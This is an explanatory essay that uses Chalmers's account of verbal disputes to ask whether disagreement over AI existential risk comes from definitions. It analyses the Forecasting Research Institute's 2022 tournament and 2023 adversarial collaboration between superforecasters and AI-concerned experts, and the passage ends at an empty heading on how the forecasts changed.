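# Is disagreement about AI risk a matter of definitions? Evidence from two forecasting exercises

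## Verbal and substantive disagreement, and how forecasts can tell them apart

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about how likely it is to destroy humanity. Some put the chance far below 1%, others above 50%. This probability is informally called "p(doom)", but "doom" has no settled definition. Some people use it to mean that every human dies. Others also count a permanent collapse of civilization, or a world in which people survive under the rule of AI systems. Part of the spread could therefore come from people answering different questions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that imprecise terminology may account for some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, ran two exercises that provide evidence on this: a tournament in 2022 and a smaller follow-up, the collaboration, in 2023. Both gave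 people on opposite sides the same written definitions. Interpreting the results requires knowing what a dispute about words would look like in a set of forecasts.

### Two people, 5% and 20%

Suppose Anna says her probability of doom by 2100 is 5%, and Tom says his is 20%. An example with four possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, can show how this gap could arise. The figures are invented.

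| Outcome by 2100 | Verbal: Anna | Verbal: Tom | Substantive: Anna | Substantive: Tom | Mixed: Anna | Mixed: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Civilization collapses for good, few survive | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| AI takes control, most people live on | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| None of these | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% | 88% | 80% |

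In the verbal case, Anna and Tom expect the same things. Anna calls the first two outcomes doom and gets 5%, while Tom adds the third and gets 20%. Once Tom learns Anna's definition, he can say that his probability under it is also 5%, which resolves the disagreement. In the substantive case, both count only the first two outcomes, but Tom still gets 20% because he thinks extinction is six times as likely as Anna does. Clarifying the definition would not resolve this disagreement, since they already share one.

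Real disputes are more likely to resemble the mixed case, in which Anna counts two outcomes and Tom three, and they also disagree about how likely those outcomes are. If both adopt Anna's definition, the forecasts become 5% and 10%, and 10 of the original 15 percentage points of disagreement disappear. If both adopt Tom's, the forecasts become 12% and 20%, and only 7 points disappear. How much of the dispute was verbal therefore depends on which definition they choose. It also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Moving from Anna's definition to Tom's widens the gap from 5 points to 8, but Tom's forecast falls from twice Anna's to about 1.7 times.

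Even one person can give several estimates of AI risk. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay criticizing the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone and about an 8% chance that people will use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Its author could honestly answer 2.6% or something near 10%, depending on what the questioner has in mind.

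### Chalmers's definition and his test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. If it arises only partly for that reason, he calls it partly verbal, which covers the mixed case above. His lead example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and bystanders argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it and at its left. Once the bystanders separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

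A quick way to check whether a disagreement is verbal is to ask whether the parties would still disagree about the sentence if they agreed on what the disputed word means. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says that people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

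People often cannot state what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not rely on definitions, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose settlement would at least partly settle the original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Otherwise it was, with an exception discussed below. A variant replaces the banned word with two numbered ones. Let doom-1 be the first two outcomes in the table and doom-2 the first three. In the verbal case, Anna and Tom both give 5% to doom-1 and 20% to doom-2. In the substantive case, Anna gives 5% to doom-1 and 20% to doom-2, while Tom gives them 20% and 35%.

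Chalmers warns that the replacement word can be ambiguous too. In his example, two philosophers who give up the phrase "free will" may still disagree about whether moral responsibility is possible in a deterministic world. That disagreement looks substantive, but they may mean different things by "moral responsibility", and then they have to run the test again on that phrase. The same could happen to Anna and Tom if they gave up "doom" and talked about "AI takeover". Anna might picture machines seizing power by force, while Tom also counts a slow handover in which governments and companies leave more and more decisions to software.

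The exception is words so basic that no simpler words can replace them. Chalmers includes certain moral terms here, because two people can agree on every other fact about an act and still really disagree about whether it is right. "Doom" also carries a value judgment. Anna may leave out the third outcome because she thinks a comfortable life under AI rule would be tolerable, while Tom may include it because he thinks it would be a disaster. They would then have a real disagreement even though their probabilities match in every row. Their disagreement is merely verbal only if they would also judge a world under AI control alike, and matching forecasts cannot confirm this because they show only that two people expect the same events.

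### What forecasts should show

The writer of a well-made forecasting question does much of this in advance by replacing the loose word with an operationalization, meaning the exact wording and rules that decide whether the question resolves yes or no. We can then use Chalmers's test to make predictions about the probabilities forecasters give.

If the dispute is verbal, the two sides' first forecasts of the same precisely defined outcome should agree, even before any debate, because neither side needs persuading. If their forecasts differ at first and converge over weeks of debate, the disagreement was substantive and the debate reduced it.

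If a dispute is verbal, forecasts of separately described outcomes should also match. This is a stricter test than comparing totals, because two people can give the same total while disagreeing about each outcome. If Anna gives 9% to extinction and 1% to collapse, and Tom gives 1% and 9%, both give 10% under a definition that covers both outcomes. When the organizers widen or narrow the definition, people in a verbal dispute should change their forecasts by similar amounts. People in a substantive disagreement may match under one definition but not another. If the definition covered only extinction, Anna would give 9% and Tom 1%.

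Participants can read the same written definition differently. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone, for example, participants may disagree about whether AI caused the extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues attached a separate definition of "cause" to their main question, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), their account of the collaboration. But participants can interpret that definition differently too, and a busy participant may answer the question they expected to find. In either case, a gap that remains under the shared definition is still partly verbal.

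People can also agree on a sentence while picturing different things, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Anna and Tom may both think it very likely that AI will outdo people at most work by 2100. If Anna imagines better office software and Tom imagines machines that run companies and armies, they disagree despite their matching forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, similarly complains in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people who give the same number may have very different models of what will happen.

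The word "probability" can be misread too. Lohn asks the reader to imagine having seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. The ordinary probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

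In Anna and Tom's case, this produces a verbal dispute that no definition of doom would reveal. Suppose both assign 0.05 to catastrophe, 0.20 to no catastrophe and 0.75 to ignorance. Anna reports 5%, which is how strong she finds the case for catastrophe. Tom reports the probability of catastrophe, which he calculates as 20% by dividing 0.05 by the 0.25 not assigned to ignorance. Lohn proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side. This is probably less of a problem for people who have had many probabilities scored against events, since they learn from the scoring what the number is supposed to mean.

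### Superforecasters and the year 2100

Superforecasters are generalists who have shown unusual accuracy in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about world events that resolve within two years. The term comes from research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the collaboration. A common scoring rule counts an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so a lower score is better. If 2100 arrives without doom, Anna's 5% scores 0.0025 and Tom's 20% scores 0.04. Anna's score is better, but that proves little, because an event with a true chance of 20% fails to happen four times out of five. Scores become informative over many questions, and doom by 2100 is only one. Its answer is also decades away, and nobody could score the forecasts if everyone died.

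A good record on short-term questions also doesn't automatically carry over to long-term ones. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody yet knows how far accuracy falls over many decades. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence of care with probabilities but weak evidence for any particular number about 2100. A test for verbal disputes does not require the right answer, because it compares forecasts with each other.

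### Adversarial collaboration

The 2023 exercise was an adversarial collaboration, a form of study from psychology in which people who disagree work together and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed and named the idea, unaware that Latham and Locke had done something similar in 1988. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he presents it as an alternative to "angry science", the usual exchange of critiques and replies in which each side attacks the other's weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes a point.

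One early collaboration, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), was partly about the meaning of a word. It studied a well-known error in which people read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of activism, and tend to judge that more women like her are bank tellers and feminists than are bank tellers, which is impossible. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, the way "friends and colleagues" on a guest list means both sets of people, in which case their answer was not an error. Kahneman doubted that participants read it that way. They agreed to test a less ambiguous phrase, "and are", with Mellers as arbiter.

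In one experiment each student judged a single description of Linda. On average, the students estimated that 21 of 100 such women were bank tellers. Other students estimated the number of feminist bank tellers at 30 with the "and" wording and 22 with "and are", so the clearer wording removed the error. In another experiment students first ranked the description among five others, and the error returned under both wordings. The average estimates were 14 for bank tellers, 26 for feminist bank tellers with "and", and 23 with "and are". This is close to an experimental version of Chalmers's test, and replacing the word removed the effect in only one of the two experiments. The authors still disagreed at the end about what the results showed.

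Kahneman came to expect that even successful collaborations would change few minds. He found that people can accept a test as fair in advance and then, on seeing an unwelcome result, quickly think of a reason it does not count against them, as he had done himself. So a gap between AI forecasts that persists through weeks of argument may reflect ordinary stubbornness as well as good reasons on each side. Stubbornness is a poorer explanation for a gap that remains under a shared definition, because people can adjust their forecasts to the definition without giving up a belief. Tom does this when he moves from 20% to 5% because "doom" now means something narrower, although a person known for a particular number might be reluctant to change it.

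The institute designed neither exercise to separate verbal from substantive disagreement. In the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the dispute: too little engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and deeper differences in worldview. None of these concerns wording. Participants received the written definitions before they made their first forecasts, and no comparison group forecast an undefined "doom". The forecasts can therefore show how much disagreement remained under shared definitions, but not how much the definitions had already removed.

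## The 2022 tournament: shared definitions and an eightfold gap

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he and his colleagues had found earlier estimates of AI risk hard to compare. Some people had estimated the chance that AI would have a bad effect of some kind, others the chance that it would cause human extinction. The team therefore spent about six months writing definitions. Karger said participants got about three pages on what counted as an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

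### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. In a summary of the AI results, the institute and Hadshar count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but their table lists forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so they may have swapped the two totals. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 were AI experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes the typical expert as someone working on these issues at a university, research lab or think tank.

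Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run.

Participants first recorded their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each merged team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Participants worked on an online platform and explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

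The first stage matters most for detecting a verbal dispute, because participants already had the shared definitions and nobody had yet argued with anyone.

### Rewards for questions nobody can score yet

Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones. A forecaster whose payment depended on what happens by 2100 would have had to wait 78 years to be paid.

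For dates after 2030, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. Suppose Tom puts the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 20% but predicts a median of 1% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. Anna puts it at 5% and predicts a median of 5% for both groups. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Tom gets the better score, although his own forecast is much further from both medians than Anna's.

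The hope behind reciprocal scoring is that people who can predict what careful forecasters will conclude are also good at judging the evidence themselves. Hadshar and the institute cite evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the median for all superforecasters, but that group was only five people. The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and this advantage may have nothing to do with judgment, since they are a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

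Under this scheme, participants had to guess how other people would answer the question as written, which gave them a reason to read the definitions but no direct reason to move their own forecasts toward anyone else's. The institute rewarded persuasion separately, with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

### What counted as catastrophe and extinction

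The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of all humans within a five-year period, and extinction as AI either wiping out humanity or reducing the world's population below 5,000. With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million, while under the extinction definition fewer than one person in a million could survive.

Neither threshold covers everything people call doom. A world in which AI systems take control and most people live on, the third outcome in Anna and Tom's table, would meet neither. A collapse that killed half of humanity evenly over a century wouldn't count either, because it would take too long. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people but might not qualify, since the deaths were spread over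 decades. The institute did not ask about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, partly because experts had advised that the damage would come too slowly to meet the threshold.

Judging by their written arguments, many participants took the extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors literally. Several teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes may have about ten thousand members, twice the threshold. Someone answering a vague question about doom would hardly have needed these arguments.

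Comparisons with estimates from outside the tournament are less reliable. Alexander writes that the philosopher Toby Ord put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 16%, 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his period runs to 2120. Permanent rule by AI systems could count under his definition but not under the tournament's. Part of the sixteenfold gap may therefore come from the difference in definitions, but measuring how much would require a forecast from Ord under the tournament's definition.

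### An eightfold gap, and where it disappears

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. It compares superforecasters with AI experts in the AI rows, with nuclear experts in the nuclear row, and with all the experts together in the rows for any cause. "Natural causes" covers events such as asteroid impacts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
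| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 | 0.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 | about 0 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, however, the gap on nuclear extinction is almost as large as the gap on AI extinction. "Nuclear war" is much less ambiguous than "AI catastrophe", so a gap of that size can arise without any special confusion about AI.

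The biological questions are harder to compare. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organizers left the question about them out of the main tournament and asked it in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters' median in that survey was 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction by 2100. For severe non-engineered pandemics, which have centuries of records, Alexander reports 8% from the experts and 4% from the superforecasters, only a twofold gap.

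The natural extinction row is the most useful for separating disagreement about definitions from disagreement about risk. If the superforecasters had a narrower idea of extinction than the experts, perhaps because they took the 5,000 threshold more seriously, they should also have given lower forecasts for asteroids, but the two groups gave almost the same number. This isn't conclusive, because known rates of asteroid impact give everyone a similar starting point, and some participants may have used those rates without thinking about survivors. Still, the similar forecasts make it unlikely that different readings of "extinction" produced the eightfold gap on AI. Participants could also have differed over what it means for AI to "cause" a death, which has no counterpart in the asteroid question.

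Another question comes close to Chalmers's method of elimination, because participants could answer it without a view on what "catastrophe" means. They forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Karger, the AI experts gave this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 2% to 3%, a difference of about a factor of ten. Karger thinks the answers help explain the gap on risk, because someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly and under regulation will also tend to expect less danger from it. The groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The institute defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060.

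The wording of a survey after the tournament makes it hard to tell whether the pace of AI development is part of the explanation, as the results seem to suggest. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. The same people had earlier given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI, so Hadshar and the institute conclude that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast. But the survey question, as they quote it, was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause or give any further definition. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%. Much of the apparent increase could come from the change in wording,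 although the groups are not exactly the same and participants may have assumed the question was about AI.

### How little the forecasts moved

In the first stage, the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio only fell from twelvefold to eightfold. Most of the change came from the experts, though the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, moving away from the experts' figure.

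Karger advises against reading much into this change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they were not, because the forecasters had spent months discussing the question in teams. News during those months could also have reassured the experts. Dropout could also explain the change. A commenter on the institute's announcement put it at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If the first and last medians cover different people, the experts' median could have fallen because worried experts left, without anyone changing their mind.

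In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that, across the tournament as a whole, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The first forecasts are more informative about definitions than this lack of movement, because they already showed a twelvefold gap when participants had the written definition but had not yet seen anyone else's number. If the dispute were purely verbal, the definition should have settled it by then, at least among participants who had read the question.

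### What the critics said

Some forecasters had not read the questions carefully. One participant complained in a comment that some had given an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, remembered how tedious it was to keep rewording a general skepticism about existential risk to fit slightly different questions. That person dropped out early, but any skeptic who thinks talk of extinction is overblown may put down a tiny number for every version of the question, whatever the definition. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk, which fits this explanation to some extent but would also fit a real difference of opinion about how fragile the world is.

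Alexander considered several reasons to dismiss the results and rejected most of them. He thought bad incentives were an unlikely explanation, because participants had little to gain from shading a forecast between 0.4% and 3%. He also didn't think the forecasters were incompetent, since both groups gave sensible and similar answers wherever good historical data existed. He took more seriously the possibility that they didn't know enough about AI. He thought many had probably never met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. He still called the result a real, strong disagreement, and lowered his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

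Much of his case relies on Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he could see only a small fraction of the participants. He thought the organizers had divided the effort at persuasion among too many questions, 59 in all, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had some success with a participant who believed that AI could not understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical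 treatment of causation, and the participant began to see the problem as solvable. He guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become.

A participant on the other side of the debate, also commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed with McCluskey's criticism but found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views. A biology expert reported being unable to convince the superforecasters that synthetic biology had created new ways to kill large numbers of people, partly because the rules on dangerous information limited what anyone could say.

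Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread with hours or days between replies. He kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind a disagreement. Someone else recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the original forecast had faded from memory. Karger accepts some of this criticism. The organizers never required people to meet by video or directed them to the exact points on which they differed.

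These complaints are believable, but the institute also found that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. If idle teammates had been the main obstacle, more of the people who did argue should have been persuaded. Arguing about too many things at once could still have held them back.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In their data, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This would explain why the gap persisted even if everyone understood the question, but not why it existed at the start.

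The experts who signed up were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger adds that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they thought the risks weren't real.

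A second study could test some of these explanations. If people stayed apart because there were too many questions, comment threads were slow or participants never took in each other's arguments, then a smaller group that discussed only AI, with more time and live conversation, should disagree less. The institute set up the 2023 collaboration partly to test this. It could also recruit people who knew more about AI, but it could not learn what a representative group of machine-learning researchers would say from a small group chosen for their opposing views. More discussion would also be a poor test of the explanation about embarrassment, because 2100 would be just as far away.

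### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, some of the shorter-run questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organizers scored 38 of them, out of 172 questions overall. That total is higher than McCluskey's 59, probably because the institute counted each date as a separate question.

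Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

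AI was an exception, because it changed faster than either group expected. Three of the questions were about the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

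| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave higher probabilities to all four results, averaging 24.6% compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. They expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million. Karger said in 2024 that both figures would turn out too low.

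The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. On AI, too, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, but there it made their forecasts more accurate. This may partly explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

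A difference that the organizers can score is good evidence of substantive disagreement. When Anna and Tom forecast a score on MATH, each loses points by answering a different question from the one the organizers wrote. If Anna gives a result a 21.4% chance, Tom gives it 9.3%, and it happens, Tom loses more points than Anna and cannot recover them by explaining what he meant. Forecasters could still misread the question, and for the Olympiad someone had to decide whether a gold-level performance counts as winning a gold medal. But a test score is a number, which leaves very little to misread, so the groups really did expect different rates of progress in AI.

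That does not show which group is right about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Karger had expected something like this, because participants with high and low estimates of AI risk had given similar short-run forecasts. The groups did differ in how much AI progress they expected, but on this evidence that explains little of the difference in their risk estimates.

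As with Anna's 5% and Tom's 20%, survival to 2100 would do little to show which group's extinction forecast was better. The experts' median implies a 97% chance that AI will not cause extinction by then, and the superforecasters' median implies 99.62%, about 1.03 times as high. The experts' probability of Olympiad gold by July 2025 was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so that result separates the groups far more clearly.

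More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The organizers left the decision to Bostrom instead of defining the term themselves. That makes the question easy to score but harder to interpret, because participants had to forecast Bostrom's use of the term as well as the progress of AI.

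## The 2023 collaboration: eight weeks of argument over one definition

The collaboration ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and centered on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute recruited 22 people, paid them by the hour and put each of them on regular video calls with someone from the other side.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

All eleven skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The institute chose people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Despite their low forecasts, many described themselves as concerned about advanced AI. One participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, wrote that skeptics consider a 1% risk high.

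For the other group, the institute wanted people it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, including people at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these recruits also had good public track records on short-run forecasts.

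Choosing people this way guaranteed a much larger gap than the tournament's, where the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was only 3%. Everyone in the concerned group was also a domain expert, while most skeptics were generalists with a forecasting record, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of training in forecasting.

The recruitment thresholds are a small check on whether wording mattered. The institute presumably expected forecasts above 10% from the eleven experts because of views they had expressed elsewhere, under whatever definition they had in mind. Three of them gave 10% or less on the written question, including one who gave 4%. Among the skeptics, two who had been below 1% for extinction gave 3% and 1.5% for existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse. Both results would make sense if some people had changed their answers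 to fit the definition. But the institute may have guessed wrong about the three experts, and the skeptics may have raised their forecasts because of AI news in the six months or so since the tournament ended.

### The reading, the calls and the hours

The institute asked the skeptics to prepare by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world within decades. They also received other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

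Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching program for the concerned group. This imbalance made sense as a response to the complaint that superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. It was a weaker response to readers of the tournament results who suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

Most of the arguing took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with a member of the other group, so in eight weeks they could speak directly with only about four of the eleven people on the other side. Each pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour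 calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

In one forum thread, Kim, a skeptic, used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI about as good as a human researcher and about as expensive, and doubted that it would speed up its own development explosively. Kim argued that books and computer chips had also helped people make more books and better chips, without any explosion. Xander, a concerned participant, replied that AI researchers would cost far less than human ones and soon surpass them. Dean, another skeptic, reminded Xander that they were discussing human-level AI, which could not immediately invent exotic technologies, and that new data centers would still take years to build. By then they had settled what "AGI" meant for this argument, but they still disagreed about how fast progress would be.

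The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week, or 24 to 80 hours over the eight weeks. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics' extra reading and sessions explain some of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons. The study is therefore better evidence of how skeptics respond to long exposure to the case for concern than of how concerned experts respond to the skeptical case.

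### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The written question defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if it begins before 2100 and keeps either world GDP below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population below one million, for at least a million years without a break. World output in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so the economic condition requires a fall of about 99%. A billion subsistence farmers who each produced less than $1,000 worth of goods a year would meet it if output stayed that low for a million years. The population condition is much harsher, since it leaves fewer than one person in 8,000 alive.

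AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel chosen in advance believes that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI technology after 2022. The panel consists of researchers at Open Philanthropy, half of them working on global health and well-being and half on long-run risks to humanity. Even if every researcher working on long-run risks blamed AI, more than 60% of those working on global health and well-being would have to agree. Nobody could convene the panel after an extinction or wait a million years to check the population, so the rules only define what forecasters should imagine.

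The rule about causes is broad, because AI doesn't have to act on its own or intend harm. It covers the earlier example of terrorists with an AI-designed virus, as long as the panel thinks they would have failed without AI. Blake, a skeptic, discussed the same rule when forecasting whether AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years. Blake expected AI to be so widespread that it would probably play a major part in almost any disaster on that scale, except an asteroid impact. Blake still gave the outcome only a 1.5% chance, so a narrow reading of "cause" cannot explain the low forecast.

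The definition of a human is also broad. A biological creature counts if an unbroken chain of live births connects it to people alive in 2022, or if it could produce viable offspring with them. It also counts if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors, randomly selected from major universities in 2022, would identify it as *Homo*, the genus that includes modern humans. The ancestry condition matters because a million years is several times as long as our species has existed. Descendants who had evolved into something quite different would still count as human.

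If all humans choose to become digital entities, that does not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain. A panel of the funder's researchers would decide borderline cases. The word "choose" could be hard to interpret, for example if people became digital because AI systems had left them few other ways to live.

Above all, the definition leaves out a future in which AI systems rule and people survive, which is the third outcome in Anna and Tom's table. AI could make every important decision forever, and treat people well or badly, without causing an existential catastrophe under this definition. The collaboration's definition is close to Anna's idea of doom and narrower than Tom's. Concerned participants who shared Tom's idea had to leave part of their worry out of their forecasts, and one lowered a forecast during the project for roughly this reason.

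The rules may not exclude this future completely, because they don't specify whether world GDP includes what AI systems produce for themselves. For a separate question about economic growth, the institute left out production by AI that humans do not control. A participant who did the same here could classify a rich planet ruled by AI as a collapse, since its people might produce almost nothing.

Disasters from which humanity recovers do not count either, even if recovery takes tens of thousands of years. The tournament counted AI reducing the population below 5,000 as extinction, whatever happened afterwards. The collaboration counted such a fall only if the population then stayed below a million for a million years. It also counted a permanent collapse that left hundreds of thousands of people alive, which the tournament's extinction question did not. Forecasts from the two exercises are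 therefore not directly comparable.

### How the forecasts changed

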